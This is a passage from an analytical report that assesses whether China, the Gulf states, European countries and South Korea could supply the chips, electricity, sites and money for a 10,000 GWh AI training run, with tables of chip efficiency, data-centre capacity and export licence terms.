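| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The 1.5 million chips have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce in the same year. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for inference. These could probably do some training too, but their slow memory would make them wait for data more often.

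An Ascend 910C has the same power rating as an H100, so the 100-day run would need about 3 million 910Cs. A year-long run would need 800,000 to 900,000. Huawei made about 2.3 million Ascend chips in 2025 and 2026 together. The year-long run would use more than a third of these, or more than half of those with high-bandwidth memory.

Other Chinese companies make far fewer AI chips than Huawei. Cambricon, one of the larger ones, shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025. These companies' software and networks differ from Huawei's, and there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model on several brands at once.

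### Huawei's plans to 2031

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each chip. The 970 would be the first Ascend to approach the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024.

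The Ascend 990, due in 2030, would be the first chip to use LogicFolding, Huawei's name for stacking layers of circuits. Huawei wants to use much older machines to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a better process in 2028.

Stacking large chips is hard because a single defect can ruin the stack. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work at the same defect rate. A stack needs two working chips, so the share of working stacks falls to about 1%. Huawei can use smaller chips, as it already does in the Ascend 950, but then it must join more of them.

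Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips with large systems. It plans to sell a system of 8,192 closely connected chips in late 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, while data in Huawei's largest systems has to pass through shared links that can become congested. How well Huawei's systems work for training will depend heavily on the software.

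DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but software problems kept it from completing a run, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

### Export rules and imports

American rules limit sales of AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines to China, and bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Chinese companies. Huawei got around the TSMC restriction in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo.

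The rules for finished chips have changed repeatedly. Nvidia legally delivered about a million AI chips to China in 2024, mostly versions with performance reduced to meet the limits at the time. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for one of these, the H20, and in July Nvidia said it would get licences to resume sales. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. It is unclear how many H200s have reached China since.

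Renting chips abroad has also become harder because of the November 2026 licence rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies. A run in a foreign data centre would also not use China's main advantage, its electricity.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) reports that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for their most important training. If the government wanted to begin a large run in 2027, it would probably try to combine the Nvidia chips already in the country. Those chips belong to many companies, though, and the weaker ones would do less computation with the same electricity.

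### What 10,000 GWh would buy on Chinese chips

At its rated power, a 910C performs about half as many 16-bit operations per joule as a B200. It also can't do the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that doubles the B200's speed. Utilisation tends to be lower too. Huawei reported about 30% for a training run on some 6,000 Ascend chips.

The best evidence on larger clusters comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that these were probably Ascend 910Bs, which are an older type, or similar chips. They estimate that the run took 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about 1.7 million chip-days, including time lost to failures. If the overheads were the same as at Grok 4's site, the run would have used about 30 GWh.

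| Chips | Operations per joule | 10,000 GWh buys | Compared with B200, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 16-bit | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 100% |
| Ascend 950DT, 8-bit | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 42% |
| Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 40% |
| Ascend 910B, as estimated for LongCat | 0.9 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 21% |

The 910C and 950DT rows assume 30% utilisation. The 950DT row is the least certain because its power use comes from Epoch AI's forecast for the fifth Horinger building, which is due to open in February 2028. Only the LongCat row includes lost time. The B200 would lose some too, though probably less.

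With the same energy, a Chinese run would therefore do about 60–80% less computation than an American run on B200s in 16-bit arithmetic, and 80–90% less if the American developer used 8-bit arithmetic. The Chinese run would still be roughly four to seven times the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run.

The loss could be much smaller in reinforcement learning, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, although one GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs. China could use its electricity efficiently for reinforcement learning if it had enough chips.

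### Can more electricity make up for weaker chips?

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham come closest to answering yes. They argue that export controls increasingly influence how Chinese companies design models and clusters, rather than whether they can build them. They estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips could complete the main training of a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days. The Chinese company Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, and Western commentators have described it as a frontier-class model.

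China could afford the extra electricity. Matching the 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP of the B200 run would take about 25,000 GWh with 910Cs, or 47,000 GWh at LongCat's efficiency. That is 0.2–0.4% of China's yearly consumption. At $40–100 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity would add $0.6–3.7 billion to the cost, which is little compared with the price of the chips.

But using more electricity takes more chips. Using 25,000 GWh in 100 days would take about 8 million 910Cs, more than five years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Blablová and Rahman made a similar argument in 2025 and expected the manufacturing and software problems to hold China back for the rest of the decade. Some of their evidence is now out of date. At the time, Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand Ascend chips, and its reported production target for 2025 was about half of what Epoch AI now estimates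 it made. But Nvidia's output has also grown quickly and is still about 25 times Huawei's in computing power.

The main limit on a run of this size is the number of chips. K3 needed an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than 1% of what 10,000 GWh would provide even on Chinese chips. China can train competitive models with far less than 10,000 GWh, but that doesn't show that it could carry out the larger run.

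### Money and authority

China can afford to build a site for the training run. At Horinger's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a site for the year-long run would cost $43 billion, and one for the 100-day run would cost $157 billion. The country plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, according to 凤凰网科技. The site for the 100-day run would take more than half of that, so the government would probably need to add money to keep the rest of the plan.

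China also has unusually strong powers to organise a run. State companies own most of the grid, the state-owned China Telecom is one of the largest builders of data centres, and officials decide where large projects go. The government could tell Huawei to supply one project first, which would be harder for the US government to do with Nvidia.

There is no public sign that Beijing plans to use these powers for a single giant run. The dozens of companies that share China's chips are already short of them. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it lacked computing power. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, around 2% of what the year-long run would need. Taking hundreds of thousands of chips from such companies for a year could set back the industry the government wants to help.

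### 2027 to 2030

| Date | Year-long run on Chinese chips | 100-day run on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Possible on paper, with more than a third of Huawei's output from 2025 and 2026 | Not enough chips |
| End of 2028 | Possible, but still a large share of the national supply | Would need most of the chips Huawei has made since 2025 |
| 2030 | Feasible | Feasible if memory production grows very quickly |

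The entry for 2027 is optimistic. Developers would have to connect chips from many sites, or install nearly all new ones in one place. They would also need software that works on 800,000 chips, and the largest known run on Chinese hardware used only about 50,000. A year-long run starting in late 2027 or 2028 seems more realistic.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. This is barely more than in 2026, because its stockpile of foreign memory will be gone. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes for Huawei would raise production to 11 million, but it would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.

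The outlook for 2030 is much better but very uncertain. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grows to 18 times its level at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12–18 million H100-equivalents in a year. Even if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the 100-day run would need about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a third of that output. Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million a year by 2028, so an American project could be far larger by then.

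Imported chips could help China sooner than Huawei's new ones. The H200 has the same power rating and arithmetic speed as the H100, so a year-long run would need about 900,000 of them. China legally received roughly that many Nvidia chips in 2024.

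## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia could pay for a 10,000 GWh run, and in winter both probably have enough idle power stations to supply one. Neither has enough chips or a large enough data centre. The first 200 MW of the UAE's planned AI campus, which builders finished in December 2026, would need almost six years to use that much electricity. Both countries also depend on American chips, and the US government sets the terms on which they can buy them.

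### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes a 5 GW campus, the largest outside the United States, that would start with a 1 GW data centre. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

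The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced AI models. Running models for them would be inference, so a long training run would have to compete with it for chips.

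In early December, G42's subsidiary Khazna finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 MW (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). Khazna is now testing the equipment before regular use and preparing for the next phase (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). The campus therefore probably has little or no computing in service yet. Khazna is also about to hand over a separate 100 MW data centre in Ajman, north of Dubai (MEED, *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres*, 2026).

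### Humain and Neom

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund (PIF) set up in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of AI computing by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). All the data centres in the country, including those that do no AI work, had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026.

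Humain's largest known site is at Oxagon, the industrial zone of Neom on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus there (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of DataVolt's data centre at $1 billion. If that is the price of the first 100 MW, it would cover the building and its power equipment but not the chips. In October the cloud company Nebius became the campus's first customer (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026).

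Humain's signed financing is much smaller than its targets. In November it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) gives the breakdown:

- Up to $293 million is for chips with about 25 MW of IT power. At Epoch AI's price for computing hardware, 25 MW would cost about $750 million, so Humain will need more money even for these.
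- Up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW of computing in future.

The two loans turn just over half of a non-binding January 2026 agreement into firm commitments. Nexithon Technologies sees them as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. Chips are still the tighter limit for a 10,000 GWh run, but grid connections take years to build, so it makes sense to start on them early.

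Humain's larger chip purchase is still only a plan. In October the company said it would work with Nvidia to add as much as 84 MW of AI computing capacity, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). That is about 27,000 chips, and Humain gave no contract value, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

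| Project | Capacity | Status in December 2026 | Time to use 10,000 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, first two buildings | 200 MW | Built, in commissioning | 5.7 years |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Under construction | 14 months |
| Abu Dhabi campus, full plan | 5 GW | Planned, under revision | 83 days |
| Humain's chip loan | 25 MW | Signed | 46 years |
| Humain's plan with Nvidia | 84 MW | Announced | 14 years |
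| Neom, first phase | 100 MW | Under construction | 11 years |
| Neom, full plan | 1.5 GW | Planned | 9 months |
| Humain's target for 2030 | 1.9 GW | Target | 7 months |

The times assume that every chip works on the run and that the capacities refer to IT power, though the companies don't always specify whether they do. Some of the Saudi rows probably overlap.

Stargate UAE is the only project under construction that could finish the run in a reasonable time. If its full gigawatt of capacity came online at the end of 2027 and powered only this run, the run would end in early 2029.

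### Power in summer and winter

The original plan was to supply the Abu Dhabi campus with nuclear, solar and gas power. The UAE's four reactors at Barakah have a capacity of 5.6 GW, the same as the peak of the 100-day run, but other customers already use their output.

In January 2025 the state renewable energy company Masdar announced a project that would combine 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW from 2027. It would generate almost 8,800 GWh a year, close to what a year-long run needs. Over 100 days it would provide only 2,400 GWh, so gas plants would have to supply most of the electricity for the shorter run.

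Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. That matches Ember's figures, which put the country's average load at about 20 GW. Demand varies widely by season, however, because air conditioning uses so much of the Gulf's electricity. The table uses rough assumptions of summer demand 40% above the yearly average and winter demand 35% below it. Demand on the hottest afternoons is higher than the summer figure.

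| | UAE load | 4.2 GW as a share | Saudi load | 4.2 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 28 GW | 15% | 73 GW | 6% |
| Yearly average | 20 GW | 21% | 52 GW | 8% |
| Winter | 13 GW | 32% | 34 GW | 12% |

The run's share is highest in winter, but the run would also be easiest to supply then, because many power stations built for summer demand are idle. On these assumptions, winter demand in the UAE is 15 GW below summer demand, almost three times the run's 5.6 GW peak. In Saudi Arabia the gap is 39 GW. Operators need some of that time for maintenance, but a 100-day run that started in mid-November would be over by late February. The site would also need less electricity for cooling in winter.

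A single large cluster would be hardest on the UAE's grid in winter, though, because a fault that disconnected it would suddenly remove almost a third of the country's demand. Several smaller sites would reduce that risk.

The year-long run needs only 1.14 GW on average, but it has to continue through August. Its demand would add about 4% to the UAE's summer load and less than 2% to Saudi Arabia's. Both countries could probably supply it with a modest amount of new generation, as Gulf states have done for their aluminium smelters.

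### The American licences

The deals that President Trump announced in the Gulf in May 2025 could have covered more than a million advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The first licences, issued six months later, let G42 and Humain each buy only up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (MEI, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, 2026). That many chips would be about 6% of what a year-long run needs, and would fill perhaps a third to a half of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi.

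A US rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 greatly widened the UAE's access. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out different terms for different buyers:

| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies and armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until April 6, 2027 |
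| Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft | No licence needed |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | Licence needed, but the US intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless the US approves them |

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, so it would allow an Emirati ministry to buy all 560,000 chips for a year-long run without a licence. But the ministry would have to wait behind Nvidia's other customers, and the US government could change the rule if it objected to the purchase.

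The exemption for G42 and Core42 will expire in April unless they become American companies or get a new approval. Hancock reports that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. The Next Web points out that American ownership of G42 would differ greatly from the American investment it already has.

G42 must also run its licensed chips under a security system that the US Commerce Department has approved, according to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper. The UAE has promised to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, and reaffirmed this when the July rule came out, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that wrote the rule.

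These terms have critics in Washington. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls. Others distrust G42 itself. A minority staff report from the Senate Banking Committee describes close business ties between G42's chief executive and Chinese companies such as Huawei. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) cites a 2022 US intelligence assessment that G42 had given Huawei technology that later improved Chinese missiles. G42 calls that allegation "false and defamatory". A future US government could take these concerns more seriously, so the UAE's access to chips is less secure than the July rule suggests.

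Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, so Humain still needs licences. The 27,000 chips in its plan with Nvidia would fit within the 35,000 it can already buy, but some of them are newer Rubin chips that may need another licence. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Fortune that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

### Could a Gulf government order its own run?

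Few people would have to approve a run in either country. The UAE's national security adviser controls the company building the campus, and Saudi Arabia's state fund set up Humain. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute has already trained a large model, Falcon-180B, in a 180-day run. But that run took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 GWh would power one about 4,000 times as large.

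Most of the planned computing capacity already has a foreign customer. If the UAE took over Stargate UAE for 14 months, OpenAI would lose its cluster, and the US government would have good reason to stop further chip sales. Saudi Arabia would face the same problem on a smaller scale with Nebius and the American customer for the 50 MW.

A government also could not keep such a run secret from its suppliers for long. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42's sites log enough computer activity to show when a customer may be training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. G42 was using this monitoring to reassure American officials, who would probably expect to hear about a 10,000 GWh run.

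An Emirati agency would have the most freedom if it bought its own chips under the July rule and operated them itself. The exemption for agencies does not cover their contractors, so an agency that wanted G42 to run the machines would need G42 to have its own approval. If G42 became American to keep that approval, the Emirati government would have less control over the company. The UAE may therefore have to give up some authority over its data centres to keep them supplied with chips.

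If a run on this scale happened in the Gulf, an American company would most likely carry it out, so it would not be a national project.

### What the sovereign funds could pay

PIF has about $900 billion, so a $50 billion site for the year-long run would take less than 6% of it, and a $180 billion site for the 100-day run would take 20%. But much of PIF's money is tied up in companies and construction projects it could not sell quickly. It has also told the companies it owns to rely less on state money, an adviser at the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal told Fortune.

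Humain is looking elsewhere for capital, and wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres and sell shares to the public by 2029. The oil company Aramco's 49% stake also makes it easier for Humain to borrow, according to Nexithon Technologies. The $2.5 billion fund equals 5% of what the year-long site would cost. Saudi Arabia could pay for that site if its rulers put it ahead of other projects, but the 100-day site looks too expensive for now.

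The UAE is in a stronger position. Its largest fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, holds around $1 trillion by outside estimates, and Mubadala, which backs G42, had about $330 billion at the end of 2024. The 100-day site would cost about $180 billion, or 14% of the two funds' combined assets. If the UAE had to match every dollar with one in the United States, the total would be $360 billion. The UAE also has other AI commitments, including a large data centre project in France. Even G42 is looking for outside capital, though its need for American owners may be a bigger reason than a shortage of money.

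### What the war has changed

The US-Israeli war on Iran began in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war.

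The UAE has been revising its plans in response. Four of Reuters' sources said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, although the first phase would stay where it is. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule, and G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

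A developer could still do a single large run if the campus were split across several sites. Sites within the UAE would be at most a few hundred kilometres apart, much closer than those in Epoch AI's 4,800 km design. If an attack destroyed one site or cut its link, the developer could resume from saved weights on the remaining chips. If the whole campus were at one site, a successful attack could end the run and destroy much of the equipment.

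Power stations are harder to protect or move. On December 9, Yemen's Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group, said they had hit power stations at Jazan and Farasan in south-western Saudi Arabia and a gas facility at Khamis Mushait, according to Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthis claim attack on Riyadh's Kingdom Centre Tower, other Saudi targets* (2026). They said they were retaliating for Saudi air strikes on Yemen, including on its power plants. Saudi authorities confirmed that an attack the same day had damaged a skyscraper in Riyadh and injured 13 people. It was the second Riyadh skyscraper the group had struck (ABC News, *Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi rebels strike a second skyscraper in the Saudi capital*, 2026). The reports of damage to the power stations come only from the Houthis.

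Investors have not abandoned the region. Humain says its schedule has not changed, and both the Neom construction and the November loans came after the war started. But Daniel Benaim, a former US official who worked on the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for countries that had marketed themselves as safe havens. A company now choosing where to put $50 billion of chips for a year has a strong reason to prefer a site out of range of Iranian missiles.

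## Europe, Japan, South Korea and India

None of these countries could carry out a 10,000 GWh run today, although all of them can buy advanced chips and the larger economies could pay for a year-long run. South Korea is closest, with a 1.2 GW campus under construction that should be finished in 2029. France has far more electricity to spare, but its main AI site will have only a 700 MW grid connection by then. Several countries could find the power much more easily by sharing the run, but decisions would be much harder to make.

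The US government has generally treated these countries as safer customers for chips than the Gulf states. A Biden administration rule published in January 2025 would have left most sales to France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan and South Korea unlimited, while capping sales to India and most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect. India's access still looks the least secure of the group.

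### France

French nuclear reactors generated about 373 TWh in 2025, more than two-thirds of the country's electricity. Net exports reached a record 92.3 TWh, according to RTE, the transmission grid operator. The training run would use 11% of those exports.

France's electricity exports average 10.5 GW over the year, two and a half times what the 100-day run needs. RTE describes them as almost continuous, so they are much more reliable than Chile's midday solar surplus. They are least reliable on cold winter evenings, because many French homes have electric heating and demand rises by roughly 2.4 GW for every degree the temperature falls. A run between spring and autumn would avoid this problem.

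A fault that affects many reactors at once is a more serious risk. In 2022 EDF, the state-owned operator, shut down a large part of the fleet to check for and repair corroded pipes. Nuclear output fell to 279 TWh, about 80 TWh less than the year before, and France became a net importer of electricity. The exports would be reliable enough for the run in most years, but a government would need a backup plan.

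The data centre could outbid foreign buyers for French electricity, so France would not have to ban exports, which EU market rules make difficult. France's 2025 exports earned €5.4 billion, or about €59 per megawatt-hour. At that price, 10 TWh would cost a little under €600 million. Neighbouring countries would have to replace the electricity, partly by burning more gas.

France lacks a large enough site. Its flagship AI campus is at Fouju, south-east of Paris, and belongs to the state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX. The grid operator RTE has agreed to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, through equipment that could eventually carry 1,400 MW (RTE, 2026). If the campus draws three quarters of its maximum on average, it would take 26 months to use 10,000 GWh with a 700 MW connection, or 13 months with 1,400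 MW.

In June 2026 Campus AI's owners said they would add a second site and aim for up to 3 GW across France, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026). With 3 GW of facility power, the linked sites could finish the run in about six months. The government would have to persuade the other owners to give up their computing for that long, because Bpifrance, the public investment bank, is only one of the four owners.

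### The United Kingdom and Germany

The British and German governments could raise the money more easily than France's, but both countries import more electricity than they export and have long queues for grid connections. Ember found in 2025 that a new data centre in Europe's established hubs, including London and Frankfurt, typically waited seven to ten years for a connection.

In Britain, the queue of large customers waiting to connect grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the energy regulator, Ofgem. That is more than twice the country's peak demand. Many of the projects are speculative and will never be built, but a serious project can still be stuck behind them. The government is trying to move strategically important projects up the queue, including those in its AI growth zones. Giving the run priority would save years in the queue, but someone would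 still have to build the lines and substations.

High electricity prices are the other common complaint. According to interface, OpenAI paused its British data centre project in April 2026, citing electricity costs and regulatory uncertainty. British industrial users paid around £250 per megawatt-hour in 2024, roughly four times the American price. At that rate, the run's electricity would cost £2.5 billion (more than $3 billion).

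Britain's high electricity prices are a good reason for a company to build elsewhere. They matter less to a government that wants the run on its own soil, because they would add perhaps 5% to the cost of a new site for the year-long run, which is about $50 billion. For a British national project, the queue for a grid connection is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the price of electricity.

Germany's difficulty is partly geographical. Much of its wind power is in the north, while many of its factories and data centres are in the south and west. SuedLink, a direct-current line under construction between the north and south, will carry 4 GW, slightly less than the average load of the 100-day run, so a single run in Bavaria could use the whole line. A site on the north coast would not need the line, and the closed nuclear and coal plants there still have some of their grid equipment.

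The north coast would still need firm power in calm, dark winter weather. During one such spell in December 2024, the German wholesale price briefly rose above €900 per megawatt-hour. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and now relies on coal, gas and imports at these times. A developer could pause the run for the worst hours at little cost, but a windless week would be expensive. German planners would probably prefer to schedule a 100-day run in summer, while a year-long run would require new gas plants or firm imports.

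### Norway

Unlike Germany, Norway has plenty of firm electricity but a small grid for a load this size. Its reservoirs can store about 87 TWh, nearly nine times what the run would use. Its hydropower plants can produce about 34 GW, while national demand peaks at around 25 GW. In a year with normal rainfall, Norway could generate enough energy for the run and probably meet the 100-day version's 5.6 GW peak.

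Nordic grid operators keep enough reserves to survive the sudden loss of their largest single customer or export cable, about 1.4 GW. If a 5.6 GW cluster behind one connection suddenly disconnected, the loss would be four times that. The developer could divide the cluster into four or more blocks with separate lines and substations, so that one fault could not cut off all of them. Even the year-long run, which peaks at 1.5 GW, would need at least two blocks.

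Norway also has weak transmission lines between its north and south. Power is often cheap in the north because the lines cannot carry the surplus out, so the north is a good place for a data centre. OpenAI and its partners chose Narvik, in the far north, for a 230 MW site with room for another 290 MW. OpenAI pulled back from the Norwegian investment soon after pausing the British one, according to interface. Even at its full planned size, the site would have taken more than two years to use 10,000 GWh.

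Norwegian voters might object too. High electricity prices in the south have been a political issue since 2021, and in 2025 the government proposed a temporary ban on new cryptocurrency mines to save power for other industries. The training run would use 7% of the country's electricity, so spare capacity alone would not be enough to justify it.

### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union plans to support up to seven AI "gigafactories", data centres for training and running large models. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint body for supercomputing, sets their minimum sizes and maximum subsidies in *Tender Specifications* (2026).

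| | Medium sites | Large sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| H100-equivalents at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| IT power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| Most the EU will pay | €500 million each | €1 billion each | €5 billion |

All seven together could use 10,000 GWh in about 15 months if they had the minimum IT power and ran nothing else. But their chips might not need that much power. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 600,000 H100-equivalents would draw only about 510 MW, and the run would take 27 months.

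A year-long run would therefore need 8 large gigafactories if each used its full 150 MW, or 14 if each had only the minimum number of chips. The 100-day run would need 28 to 50. Bidders may build larger sites than the minimum, but the EU won't pay them more if they do.

The whole programme would have less than half the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in November 2026. It would still be a large increase for Europe, whose most powerful AI supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

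#### Money and delays

EuroHPC JU expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU and its member states would together contribute about €10 billion, and private investors about €20 billion. The EU has committed only about €1 billion of its share so far, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

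In October 2026, the EU moved the bidding deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by then is little evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last minute. In November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium sites again, to February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the large sites remained December 3.

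EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have them operating within 18 months, according to its announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The first chips might therefore be running in late 2028. Expanding to full size can take another year once the money is available, so the seven sites are unlikely to be complete before 2029 or 2030.

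#### Who could use the computing

The public money buys computing time at sites that private consortia will own and operate. The EU can cover at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If member states only match that, the public share is about a third. Under the tender, when public authorities need an exceptionally large amount of computing, such as for a large training run, the operator should try to provide it as a single block with priority. But this is a "best-efforts" promise that depends on mutual agreement, so the EU couldn't order all seven consortia to work on one run for 15 months.

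The chips will be mostly American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get them, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. American cloud companies may also become major customers, and the tender exempts their services from some of its rules on European control. Open Future, a European digital policy group, describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand for industry-led projects in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). That seems fair, and it makes the gigafactories better suited to expanding Europe's computing market than to carrying out a national project.

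### South Korea

On November 28, 2026, the Korean energy and construction company GS Group broke ground on an AI campus at Donghae, on the east coast. The first phase is 1.2 GW and a second phase would double that. The first 100 MW should open in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of the first phase by 2029, according to the Korean news report *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도* (장, 2026).

Three different budgets appear in the coverage:

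- 15 trillion won ($11 billion) for the first phase, without chips
- 30 trillion won ($22 billion) for both phases, without chips
- up to 120 trillion won ($90 billion) for both phases with AI chips and memory

The last figure comes to about $37 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's $34 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so it looks realistic. If the chips are divided evenly between the phases, the first phase would cost about $45 billion in all. GS has started building without announcing who will pay for the chips.

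A 10,000 GWh run would take the first phase about 11.5 months if 1.2 GW is the IT power, or 15 months if it is the facility power. The full campus would need six to eight months. On GS's schedule, a year-long run could begin in late 2029 or early 2030.

Donghae suits a run this size. GS operates a 1.19 GW power station there, and the east coast generates more electricity than the existing lines can carry to Seoul, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026). A data centre at Donghae could use that surplus. However, GS has not said that the station will supply the campus. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) reports that no power source was named at the groundbreaking. South Korea has no grid connections to other countries, so it would have to cover any shortfall itself.

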